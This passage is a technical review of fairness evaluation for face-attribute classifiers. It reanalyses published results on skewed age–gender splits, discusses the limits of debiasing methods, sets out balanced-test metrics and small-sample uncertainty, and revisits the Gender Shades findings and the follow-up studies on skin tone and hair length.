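They built the test set by withholding a fifth of the filtered images and keeping those of people under 30 or over 39, which left 13,129 images. They did not balance the combinations of age and gender. The training images from the same pool include 36,004 for EB1 and 16,800 for EB2, so 68.2 percent follow the EB1 pattern of young women and older men. If the withheld fifth was a random sample, about 68 percent of the test images follow that pattern too. The size of the test set is consistent with random sampling, since a random fifth of the pool should contain about a quarter as many images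 as the 52,804 in the two training splits, or 13,201.

On such a test set, a network that had learned only age would score about 68 percent after training on EB1 and 32 percent after training on EB2. The real networks also used gender, but the uneven mix still favours the one trained on EB1.

The published results make it possible to estimate what the scores would be if the two patterns had equal weight. After training on EB1, the plain network classified 59.9 percent of the EB2 images correctly. If it did equally well on the test images that follow the EB2 pattern, its accuracy x on the remaining test images must satisfy

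0.682x + 0.318 × 59.9 = 84.4

This gives x = 95.9 percent, and the average of 95.9 and 59.9 is about 78 percent. The same calculation for the network trained on EB2 gives 77 percent. The table also shows this calculation for two methods of removing age information. The last two columns are calculated from published figures, and Kim and colleagues did not report them.

| Training images and method | Opposite split | Published test accuracy | Test images like the training images | Both patterns weighted equally |
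|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB1, plain network | 59.9% | 84.4% | 95.9% | 77.9% |
| EB1, Alvi and colleagues' method | 63.7% | 85.6% | 95.7% | 79.7% |
| EB1, Kim and colleagues' method | 68.0% | 86.7% | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| EB2, plain network | 57.8% | 69.8% | 95.3% | 76.6% |
| EB2, Alvi and colleagues' method | 57.3% | 69.9% | 96.8% | 77.1% |
| EB2, Kim and colleagues' method | 64.2% | 74.5% | 96.6% | 80.4% |

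The calculation assumes that the test set keeps the 68/32 mix and that accuracy on the opposite split carries over to test images of the same pattern. The second assumption is fairly safe if the withheld images were a random sample, because the EB2 training images and the EB2-like test images would then come from the same pool, and neither set is used to train the EB1 network.

With equal weights, the difference in accuracy between the two plain networks shrinks from 14.7 points to 1.3. Both correctly classify about 95 or 96 percent of familiar combinations and 58 to 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. EB2 is less than half the size of EB1, but it seems almost as good a training set for this task.

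The recalculated scores are still higher than the 70 and 62 percent that Alvi and colleagues found. Their test set balanced the genders within each age class, which weighting the two patterns equally doesn't guarantee. They also used a different network and different filters, and their test set apparently included people in their thirties, who were missing from both training splits.

Like the earlier method, Kim and colleagues' own method uses a second network that tries to predict age from the features. The feature extractor learns to make those predictions both wrong and as uncertain as possible. On images from the opposite split, the method improved gender accuracy by 8.1 points after training on EB1 and 6.3 points after training on EB2. Its published test score after training on EB1 rose by only 2.2 points, because most of the test images were of a type the plain network already handled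 well.

A mixed test score can also hide a loss of accuracy on one kind of image. Kim and colleagues trained networks on EB2 to predict age while unlearning gender. The published test accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0 percent for the plain network to 62.4 percent with Alvi and colleagues' method and 63.0 percent with Kim and colleagues' method. Accuracy on the opposite split rose from 48.9 percent to 64.2 and 62.2 percent, respectively. For the test score to stay nearly level, accuracy on EB2-like images must have fallen from about 90 percent to 59 and 65 percent. If both kinds of image counted equally, the plain network would score about 69 percent, compared with 61 and 64 percent for the two methods. The networks trained to unlearn gender treated familiar and unfamiliar combinations of age and gender more equally, but mainly because they were much worse than the plain network at the familiar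 ones.

### A limit on removing the shortcut

Kim and colleagues suggest that their gains on faces were modest because age and gender are not fully independent, so removing information about one can damage information about the other. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, turn this idea into a theorem. It uses two quantities from information theory:

- **Mutual information**, I(Z; Y), measures how much one thing reveals about another, in this case how much the features Z reveal about the target Y. A value of zero means they reveal nothing.
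- **Conditional entropy**, H(Y | S), measures how much uncertainty about the target remains for someone who already knows the sensitive attribute S.

The theorem states that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S)

Features can't contain more information about the target alone than about the target and the group together. The information about both equals the information about the group, I(Z; S), plus anything the features add about the target once the group is known. That addition can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about the target, H(Y | S).

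In EB1, a person's age group determines their gender, so H(Y | S) is zero. If a method removed all information about age group from the features, I(Z; S) would also be zero, and the features would contain no information about gender, so a classifier could only guess it for these images.

Any feature that separates women from men in EB1 also separates the two age groups, even one like jaw shape that has little to do with age. The methods above did much better than guessing, so their features must still have distinguished the young from the old on EB1 images. An age classifier trained only on EB1 would use jaw shape to predict age, and the unlearning step would then try to remove it. An age classifier trained on photographs of both genders at every age would probably rely less on jaw shape, so unlearning could focus on removing features such as wrinkles.

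Alvi and colleagues' method lets the age classifier learn from a separate dataset, but they don't specify which images it used in the experiments with EB1 and EB2. If they used a separate dataset, that could explain why their method gained 16 and 20 points in their own tests but only about 1 point or less on gender when Kim and colleagues reimplemented it. Other differences, such as pretraining, could also matter. Alvi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on faces, while Kim and colleagues used one pretrained on everyday photographs. Age labels finer than "young" and "older" may also help, because a network can learn from them how a girl of 12 differs from a woman of 28, even though both count as "young".

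Li and colleagues conclude that no method can remove an extreme association between the target and the group without knowledge from outside the training set about cases where the two do not go together. They tested this on CelebA, with blond hair as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. They deleted all blond men and all non-blond women from the 162,770 training images, which left 89,754 images as a counterpart of EB1. Their test set had 720 images, 180 for each combination of hair color (blond or not) and gender.

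The paper's own method trains a filter that redraws each image without signs of gender while changing as little else as possible. Training requires gender labels but not hair-colour labels, so the filter can learn from other collections. One of these was FFHQ, a set of portraits from Flickr.

| Training images and method | All four cells | Blond men and non-blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells, plain network | 66.1% | 33.9% |
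| Two cells, six earlier methods | 63.2–66.8% | 29.1–33.9% |
| Two cells, filter | 66.3% | 32.2% |
| Two cells, filter also trained on FFHQ | 71.5% | 47.2% |
| Full training set, plain network | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| Full training set, filter | 89.8% | 85.3% |

With two empty cells, neither the filter nor any of the earlier methods, including Kim and colleagues', was clearly better than the plain network. Outside images helped, but the classifier still got more than half of the unfamiliar combinations wrong. Restoring the missing cells helped far more. The filter, which is designed to exploit the extra images, gained over 23 points, while the plain network gained about 10.

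### How many counterexamples are enough?

Li and colleagues also put the missing images back a few at a time. For each method, they looked for a "breaking point", the weakest association at which the method no longer did significantly better than the plain network. They give these points as values of H(Y | S), which can be converted into approximate numbers of images using their description of the training sets.

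Four of the six earlier methods reached their breaking point at about 140 blond men and 140 non-blond women in a training set of 90,000 images. They had a significant advantage at the next step, with about 280 of each, while Kim and colleagues' method needed roughly 420. A split with a few hundred counterexamples is therefore a very different test from one with none, even though both would look extreme in a summary of the dataset. The numbers would probably differ for age and gender, since they depend on how easily a network can detect the target and the shortcut.

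Nearly empty cells also occur in datasets that no one has deliberately skewed. Li and colleagues found that only 234 of the 84,434 men in CelebA are labelled as wearing heavy make-up, compared with 78,156 of the 118,165 women. When they trained a plain network to detect heavy make-up on the full training set, it scored 62.0 percent on a balanced test. Deleting every man with heavy make-up and every woman without it from the training set lowered the score only to 59.5 percent, so CelebA's natural proportions were almost as bad for this network as an extreme split.

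*EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) shows why even a few counterexamples can be so useful. The method adds two terms to the training objective. A "disentangling" term makes the features of people in the same group less similar. An "entangling" term makes features more similar for people who share the target label but belong to different groups, such as young and older women when the target is gender.

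If each class comes from a single group, the entangling term has no images to match across groups. In EB1, with ages divided only into young and older, there are no older women to match with the young women. The entangling term was more useful than the disentangling term in an experiment on handwritten digits, where 99.7 percent of the training images showed each digit on a particular background colour. A plain network reached 33.4 percent accuracy on images with random colours. The disentangling term alone raised this to 45.7 percent, the entangling term alone to 75.4 percent, and both together to 83.7 percent.

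Tartaglione and colleagues improved on earlier results with EB1 and EB2. For gender, their published test accuracies were 87.2 percent after training on EB1 and 78.2 percent after training on EB2. They used the same test design as Kim and colleagues, so the same recalculation applies. With equal weights, the accuracies are 81.4 and 83.2 percent. After training on EB1, their method is half a point ahead of Kim and colleagues' on the published scores but 0.3 points behind with equal weights. Differences this small are within the variation between training runs, and the order of the two methods depends on the mix of test images. After training on EB2, their method leads by about 3 points or more on both the published and the equally weighted scores.

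The results for age are a clearer advance. After training on EB2, the network predicted age correctly for 74.3 percent of the EB1 images, compared with 48.9 percent for a plain network and about 62 percent for Kim and colleagues' method. Unlike the two earlier methods, it also kept most of its accuracy on familiar combinations, at about 89 percent by the same calculation. So although the theorem shows that the shortcut can't be removed completely, a network can learn to rely on it much less.

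### Age as a shortcut for gender, and gender for age

Swapping the target and the sensitive attribute can make a test harder or easier, even on the same dataset. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) split age and race in UTKFace into two groups each and built training sets in which the target was strongly tied to another label. They measured "unbiased" accuracy, which corrects for that tie. Their method blends pairs of training images that share a label but otherwise look different.

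| Target | Label tied to it in training | Plain network | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Gender | Race | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| Race | Gender | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Gender | Age | 74.1% | 77.0% |

The plain network did 18 points better at predicting age when age was tied to gender than at predicting gender when gender was tied to age. It predicted gender with 88.7 percent accuracy when gender was tied to race, so the gap is not simply due to one label being harder to predict. The network seems to rely on age much more than on race as a shortcut for predicting gender, and to rely only weakly on gender as a shortcut for predicting age.

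Hwang and colleagues start from the common assumption that networks first learn whichever pattern is easiest. On UTKFace, age may often be easier to see than gender because the dataset includes babies and young children. Most people can tell a toddler from an adult at a glance, but not always a young girl from a young boy. The FairFace model's gender labels were also less reliable for young children than for adults. If this explanation is right, changing the ages included or the cut-off between the age groups would change the result.

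By contrast, results on the IMDB splits, which use photographs of actors, give no sign that age is the easier label. On the opposite split, Kim and colleagues' plain networks classified gender correctly 58 to 60 percent of the time and age 49 to 54 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the age task may have used more than two classes.

How much special training helps also depends on which attribute is predicted and which is the shortcut. SelecMix improved gender prediction by 2.9 points when age was the shortcut, but it had almost no effect on age prediction when gender was the shortcut, because the plain network hardly used gender. Someone who tested SelecMix only on age prediction might wrongly conclude that it was useless. Two other methods that Hwang and colleagues tested did worse than the plain network in all four rows of the table.

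## Does a balanced test set fix the measurement?

On the IMDB splits, the mix of age and gender in the test images determined much of the published score. A balanced test set removes that influence by including the same number of images in every cell. Half of each group then belongs to the positive class, so the base-rate gap is zero and a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of zero. Any gap therefore comes from the classifier's errors. However, the gap can also be zero when most of the errors fall on one group. The rarest cell also limits the size of a balanced set.

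### What equal cells do to the metrics

As before, let T₁ and T₂ be the true positive rates of men and women, and F₁ and F₂ their false positive rates. When both base rates are ½, the base-rate part of the parity gap vanishes and the rest simplifies to

R₁ − R₂ = ½[(T₁ − T₂) + (F₁ − F₂)]

The parity gap is the absolute value of half the sum of the two error-rate differences. If a classifier recognises more of the older men than of the older women, but wrongly labels more of the younger women "over 35", one difference is positive and the other negative, and they can cancel.

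The accuracy difference supplies the missing half. With equal cells, a group's accuracy is the average of T and 1 − F, so

A₁ − A₂ = ½[(T₁ − T₂) − (F₁ − F₂)]

The two formulas differ only in a sign, so errors that cancel in one add up in the other. The table applies both formulas to invented classifiers, each tested on 100 faces per cell. The first row uses the error rates from the earlier 200-face example.

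| Classifier | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) | Parity gap | Accuracy difference | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Less accurate for women | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Readier to call men older | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Coin flip | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
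| Perfect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier in the second row labels 100 of the 200 men "over 35" (90 older and 10 younger) and 100 of the 200 women (70 older and 30 younger). Its parity gap is therefore zero, although it mislabels 30 percent of the women and only 10 percent of the men.

In every row, the parity gap and the accuracy difference add up to the equalized odds gap. This always holds on a balanced test set, where the parity gap is half the size of the sum of the group differences in true and false positive rates, and the accuracy difference is half the size of the difference between them. Together these equal the larger of the two rate differences, which is the equalized odds gap. If equalized odds is defined as the average size of the two rate differences instead of the maximum, it equals the larger of the parity gap and the accuracy difference.

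No fairness metric in the table distinguishes the coin flip from the perfect classifier. Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022), in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification*, point out that random answers are the easiest way to satisfy equalized odds. Giving everyone the same answer also satisfies it. For this reason, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, consider only versions of each method that keep at least 95 percent of the ordinary model's accuracy on face images, then pick the fairest.

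### Skewed training images, balanced test images

Some researchers skew only the training images and keep the test images balanced. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022), Park, Lee and colleagues did this on UTKFace with gender as the target. They grouped people by age (under 35, or 35 and older) in one experiment and by race (White or non-White) in another. In the training images, one group had 2, 3 or 4 times as many men as women, depending on the setting, and the other group had the reverse ratio.

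The base-rate gap in such a training set is (α − 1)/(α + 1), or 33, 50 and 60 points for the three settings.

Their method, FSCL, builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images similar features if they share a label and different features if they don't. If most of the women in the training set are young, the network can partly achieve this by encoding age. FSCL therefore contrasts each image only with images from the same group. The network then has to give young women different features from young men, and encoding age doesn't help with that. An extended version, FSCL+, also gives each cell equal influence on training.

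FSCL+ had the smallest equalized odds gap at every level of skew, and its lead over the other methods grew with α in the race experiment. *SHaSaM* repeats the race experiment with the same three skews and a balanced test set. Its method selects training images that are especially hard to tell apart, and it improved on FSCL in both equalized odds and accuracy at each level of skew.

Park and colleagues give two reasons for using equalized odds. Demographic parity forces mistakes when base rates differ, and equal opportunity ignores errors on the negative class, which matter just as much when the classes are "man" and "woman". *SHaSaM* adopts the same reasons. The objection to parity holds for CelebA in its natural proportions, which both papers also use, but not for their balanced UTKFace test set, where a perfect classifier meets parity. A better reason to avoid parity on that set is that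 opposite errors can cancel out.

Rosa and colleagues designed a more gradual test, based on FairFace, in which a parameter s controls the skew. They arrange the cells in a grid, with target classes along one side and groups along the other. They give two diagonally opposite corners the weight 1 − s, interpolate the weights in between, and discard images until the cell sizes match the weights. At s = 0 all cells are the same size, and at s = 1 the two corner cells are empty.

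The order of the groups changes the test, and so affects the result, even when s is the same. Rosa and colleagues had no good measure of how similar the groups are, so they used alphabetical order. With gender as the target and race as the group, this order skews Black and White faces most, in opposite directions, and leaves the middle group balanced.

They compared an ordinary classifier with their own method, BASE, which penalises differences in accuracy between groups. Both became less accurate and less fair as the skew increased, but the ordinary classifier declined faster. BASE was fairer but less accurate than the ordinary classifier when there was little skew, and both fairer and more accurate when the skew was extreme.

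The balanced test set helps explain why a fairness method can be more accurate than an ordinary network. Suppose an ordinary network is right about 95 percent of people in the common cells and 70 percent in the rare ones, while a fairer network is right about 88 percent in every cell. If four fifths of the test images come from common cells, the ordinary network is 90 percent accurate overall and the fairer one 88 percent. If common and rare cells supply equal numbers of images, the ordinary network's accuracy drops to 82.5 percent and the fairer one's stays at 88. Whether a fairness method appears to reduce accuracy can therefore depend on the mix of test images.

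Rosa and colleagues also measured equalized odds across race groups without adding skew to the training data. The table shows the largest difference between groups, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three splits of the images into training and test sets.

| Dataset and target | Ordinary classifier | With oversampling | BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, age | 45.3 ± 2.5 | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 29.0 ± 2.6 |
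| UTKFace, gender | 10.3 ± 3.2 | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 1.0 |
| FairFace, age | 23.6 ± 4.3 | 12.4 ± 0.8 | 14.8 ± 0.5 |
| FairFace, gender | 7.5 ± 1.7 | 6.9 ± 0.3 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

All the test sets were balanced, so unequal base rates can't explain the 45-point gap for age on UTKFace. The experiment doesn't establish which method is fairest for gender, because the differences between the methods are no larger than the variation between splits.

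BASE penalizes differences in accuracy, but by the formulas above, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equalized odds. A classifier can wrongly favour one answer for women and the other for men at the same rate. The "attractive" task on CelebA is close to this case, with differences of about 26.3 and 25.5 points in the ordinary classifier's two error rates. If both run in the same direction, as they did in the benchmark by Han and colleagues, a test set with equal cells would give a parity gap of about 26 points and an accuracy difference of less than half a point. Oversampling alone reduced the larger error-rate difference from 26.3 to 3.5 points, and adding the accuracy penalty reduced it only to 3.0.

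### How uncertain is a rate from 180 faces?

A balanced test set can't have more images per cell than the rarest cell contains. The official CelebA test set has 19,962 images, but only 180 of blond men. Discarding images until all four cells are the same size would leave 720 (4 × 180), less than 4 percent of the original set.

If a classifier is right about a share q of the n test images in a cell, an approximate 95 percent interval for its rate on similar photographs is

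q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n)

In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a model trained the ordinary way was 45 percent accurate on blond men. With 180 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 52 percent. The table gives the margin of error for several cells, using the CelebA test counts listed in *ExMap* (2024).

| Cell | Images | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 90% |
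|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | ±1.1 | ±0.7 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | ±2.0 | ±1.2 |
| Blond men | 180 | ±7.3 | ±4.4 |
| Any cell of a 100-per-cell test set | 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| Men with heavy make-up | 22 | ±20.9 | ±12.5 |

The last row shows why Park and colleagues excluded heavy make-up as a target after finding only 22 men wearing it in the test set. The formula is also unreliable for so few images. If a classifier got all 22 right, the formula would give a margin of error of zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as low as 85 percent.

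Discarding images from the larger cells makes the estimates for those cells less precise and doesn't improve the estimate for blond men. Suppose a classifier recognises 50 percent of the blond men and 90 percent of the blond women. The margin of error on the 40-point difference is 7.4 points with all the blond women and 8.5 points with only 180 of them. *HSFM* (2026) includes a smaller version of CelebA with 100 test images per cell, which also leaves out 80 of the 180 blond men.

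Estimating a rate of 50 percent with a margin of error of 2 points would take about 2,400 blond men. CelebA has only 1,749 in its training, validation and test sets combined.

Published error bars often measure the variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from a small test sample. For example, *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) trains each CelebA model five times and calculates its 95 percent intervals from the variation between those runs. All five models are tested on the same 180 images of blond men, so more training runs would narrow the intervals without adding information about other blond men. A complete error bar would include both sources of uncertainty, for instance by also resampling the test images.

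Chance also inflates metrics that report the largest of many differences. Jung and colleagues tested age classifiers on UTKFace with three age classes and four racial groups. Their gaps, averaged over four runs, are all multiples of a quarter point, which suggests 100 test images for each combination of age and race. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80 percent for all 12 combinations, the largest measured difference would still average about 11 points. The gaps they found, 39 points for ordinary training and 25 for a fairness method called MFD, are too large to be due to chance alone, but a gap of 10 points on the same test would be weak evidence of unfairness.

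Small cells are also vulnerable to labelling errors. If annotators wrongly marked 1 percent of the non-blond men in the CelebA test set as blond, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" would not be blond. These errors would have little effect on results from the original test set, but a balanced test set gives that cell a quarter of the weight.

A balanced set also does not represent any real population. A classifier that mislabels every blond man but is otherwise perfect correctly labels about 99.1 percent of the original CelebA test images and 75 percent of a balanced set. The balanced score makes a serious failure easier to see, but estimating how many mistakes the classifier would make on a particular website requires knowing the proportion of each group on that website.

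### Reweighting the cells

Weighting the images gives the benefits of equal cells without discarding any. In a test set of N images and four cells, each image in a cell of size n gets the weight

N/(4n)

so every cell has the same total weight. On CelebA, a blond man counts for 27.7 images and a non-blond woman for 0.51. The same result follows from calculating the true and false positive rates in each group and putting them into the balanced-set formula, so readers can often reweight published results themselves.

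In the comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, FAAP and undersampling had almost the same parity gap on CelebA. But with equal weights, the error rates reconstructed earlier give a gap of about 0.30 for FAAP and 0.04 for undersampling.

Reweighting uses every image in the large cells, but the 180 blond men still determine a quarter of the result. If the cells have similar error rates, the overall reweighted accuracy is about as precise as it would be with 2,600 images split equally among the cells. That is far more than the 720 images in a balanced subset, but far fewer than the 19,962 in the full test set. The margin of error for blond men stays at 7 points.

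The weights can also reflect unequal classes. In a town where 10 percent of both sexes are blond, the estimated parity gap is 0.1 times the difference in true positive rates plus 0.9 times the difference in false positive rates, or about 0.12 for FAAP and 0.04 for undersampling. The equalized odds gap doesn't depend on these weights, so it is easier to compare across test sets. Listing the rate, number of images and interval for every cell is even more useful, because readers can then apply their own weights and see which numbers come from very few faces.

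### Parity within a legitimate factor

Another option is to compare only people who are alike in some relevant respect. A classifier satisfies conditional demographic parity if, for every value l of a legitimate factor L,

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = men, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = women, L = l)

*Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) warns that removing justified differences between groups can create reverse discrimination. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) shows how to calculate the justified part of a difference, using the example of an invented university that admits 41 percent of men and 19 percent of women.

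| Programme | Women: applied, admitted | Men: applied, admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800, 15% | 200, 25% |
| Computer science | 200, 35% | 800, 45% |

Most women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. To find out how much of the 22-point gap in admission rates this explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues give both sexes the same admission rate in each programme. They use the average of the male and female rates, which is 20 percent in medicine and 40 percent in computer science. The university would then admit 36 percent of men and 24 percent of women, so choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 points and the other 10 are discrimination.

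How much of the gap counts as discrimination depends on which admission rate is considered fair. Using each programme's overall rate instead (17 percent in medicine and 43 percent in computer science) would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave 6.4 as discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject that choice because bias against women has already lowered the overall rate in medicine, where most women apply.

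In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend a related measure as standard statistical evidence for discrimination cases in Europe. They illustrate it with admissions to six departments at the University of California, Berkeley. Women made up 32 percent of the admitted applicants and 46 percent of the rejected ones, which suggests bias against them. Averaged over departments, weighted by number of applicants, women's shares were 42 percent of those admitted and 40 percent of those rejected.

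Small groups also make this kind of comparison difficult. Department A admitted 89 of 108 women and 512 of 825 men, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8. Wachter and colleagues attribute this difference, the largest fluctuation, to chance because few women applied there, but the margin makes that explanation unlikely. In department B, which had only 25 female applicants, the difference was 8 points with a margin of error of 19, so chance could easily explain it.

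For face datasets, what conditional parity measures depends on the legitimate factor chosen. If the factor is the true label, conditional parity requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which is equalized odds. The factor could also be the source of the image. In the earlier example of two archives, a perfect age classifier would have a parity gap of 0.30 on the combined images but zero within either archive. UTKFace doesn't record sources, so researchers can't make this comparison there.

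Someone also has to decide which factors are legitimate. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave this to the law or to experts in the field, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision-makers could pick a factor that makes their system look fair. Combining several factors is harder because each one shrinks the groups, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) points out. If 63 percent of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set are labelled "young", the same share as among all men in CelebA, dividing them by age leaves groups of about 113 and 67. For a rate of 50 percent, the margins of error grow to 9 and 12 points.

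### Empty cells

None of these alternatives works when a cell is empty, as the cells for older women and young men are in EB1. Balancing the set would mean removing every image, and reweighting would mean dividing by zero. The interval for the missing rate would run from 0 to 100 percent, and conditional parity couldn't be checked because one of the groups to compare is missing. If a gender classifier recognises 95 percent of young women and the test set has no older women, its rate for older women could be anywhere from 95 points lower to 5 points higher.

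The only real remedy for an empty cell is to add photographs of the missing people, preferably from the same sources as the rest. If all the older women came from a separate archive with blurrier pictures, a lower score for them could be due to the blur. A statistical model could estimate the missing rate from the other cells, but it would have to assume something a fairness test is supposed to check, for example that age affects women's and men's results equally.

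## Could other facial differences explain a gap between groups?

A test set with equal cells controls only the target and the group. The groups can still differ in hair length, make-up, beards, pose, lighting, image quality and exact age within a band such as "over 35". Any of these can affect a classifier's accuracy. A gap may therefore remain on a balanced test set even if the classifier would do equally well on men and women in otherwise similar photographs.

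### A gap that reverses

Suppose a classifier predicts whether people are over 35, and the test set has 100 faces in each of the four cells. Some photographs come from a studio and the others are snapshots in poor light. Half the people in every row of the table are over 35.

| Group and lighting | Faces | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, studio | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Men, poor light | 40 | 30 | 75% |
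| Women, studio | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Women, poor light | 160 | 124 | 77.5% |

The classifier correctly classifies 182 of the 200 men (91 percent) and 163 of the 200 women (81.5 percent). Yet it is 2.5 percentage points more accurate for women in both kinds of lighting. Women score lower overall because most of their photographs were taken in poor light. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

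The algebra that split the parity gap into three parts works here too. Let q be the share of a group's photographs that come from a studio, H the accuracy on those photographs and L the accuracy on the rest. Then

A₁ − A₂ = (H̄ − L̄)(q₁ − q₂) + q̄(H₁ − H₂) + (1 − q̄)(L₁ − L₂)

The first term is the effect of the lighting mix, 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The other two terms compare men and women in the same light and add up to −0.025, which leaves the measured gap of 0.095.

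Differences in exact age within a broad age band can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a classifier is meant to label everyone over 35 as "older", but it misses 30 percent of people aged 36 to 45 and 5 percent of people over 45, whatever their gender. If 60 percent of the older women but only 30 percent of the older men are aged 36 to 45, it misses 20 percent of the older women and 12.5 percent of the older men. Under equalized odds, this 7.5-point difference counts as unequal treatment because the test compares men and women with the same label without accounting for their exact ages.

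Researchers could balance the third variable as well, but each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of cells, so adding five would turn four cells into 128. They can also balance only variables that have been labelled.

### Gender Shades

The best-known dispute over third variables concerns programs that classify gender. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) describe testing three commercial gender classifiers in the spring of 2017 on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), their collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

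| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The group sizes and the other published figures fit these error rates only if each rate is the share of a group that the classifier got wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru define the rates differently, as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them shares of the classifier's answers.

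In this benchmark, skin type nearly coincides with continent. 86 percent of the African politicians have darker skin, and 97 percent of the European ones have lighter skin. The European portraits also tend to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. To check whether image quality explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits are consistent and the politicians include both skin groups. The three products misclassified 23.8, 36.0 and 33.1 percent of the darker women and none of the lighter women. That subset included only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for them could plausibly be as high as 13 percent, but the difference is still too large to be explained by chance.

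The South African check makes image quality an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't address hair, make-up or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin might not fully explain the gap, since it may correlate with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

### Is skin type the cause?

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them at IBM, took up that question within the year in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They rebuilt the benchmark with 1,204 portraits and tested the version of IBM's classifier available in August 2018. It correctly classified the gender of 82.5 percent of the darker-skinned women, 98.5 percent of the lighter-skinned women and over 99 percent of the men in both skin groups.

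They then changed the brightness of the skin in the portraits, because colour values hardly differed between light and dark skin. One method shifts the brightness by a fixed amount. The other, optimal transport, reshapes the distribution of brightness values to match that of a different skin tone, and produces more realistic pictures. If skin tone caused the errors, lightening the skin should remove them. Among 212 darker women, lightening corrected only 5 of the classifier's errors with the first method and 9 with the second. These corrections amount to 2 to 4 percentage points, while the gap between darker and lighter women was 16 points. Darkening the lighter women's skin caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

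The effect may not be exactly zero. With optimal transport, the 95 percent interval for the average change in the darker women's scores runs from 0.003 to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the misclassified women had scores too far on the wrong side of the threshold for a change of that size to alter their classification.

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of 33 misclassified darker women had short hair, so they labelled hair length by hand.

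| Group | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Errors are more common for women with short hair in both groups, and a larger share of the darker women have short hair. Applying the formula from the lighting example to these figures gives a total gap of 15.4 points. The difference in hair length accounts for 3.4 points, and the other 12 come from differences between the groups among women in the same hair category. The inputs are rough, since they imply an accuracy of about 80 percent for darker women instead of the published 82.5, but hair length, divided into two categories, clearly explains only a minority of the gap.

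In a second test, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to the face, removing all the hair, and trained new classifiers on features from two different networks. The gap between darker and lighter women was still 14 to 20 points. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any visible hair, but the test doesn't show what caused the errors in IBM's product, which may have relied on hair more than these substitute classifiers could.

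To look for other possible causes of the gap, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each picture that would produce the same answer by itself. For women it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. They suspect that classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities learn to associate make-up with women. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a simpler network trained on CelebA, and because a region that is sufficient for a correct answer isn't necessarily the source of the wrong ones.

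The gap also appears in networks trained on more balanced data. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five networks on FairFace, and all five were least accurate on Black women, averaging 74.9 percent. A shortage of training images probably doesn't explain this, because the training set had 6,137 images of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet accuracy for Middle Eastern women was the second highest among women. Krishnan and colleagues compared the positions of facial landmarks and suggest that bone structure could be the cause. But they didn't hold hair length or make-up fixed, so differences in either could also explain the results.

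Lighting matters as well, because the brightness of skin in a photograph depends on the exposure as much as on the person. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), which examined programs that compare two photographs, found more false matches when the skin in a pair of images was unusually dark or unusually bright than when it was of medium brightness. Images of African Americans were darker on average than images of Caucasians. Adjusting the lights when the picture is taken might therefore reduce a gap between groups without any change to the program.

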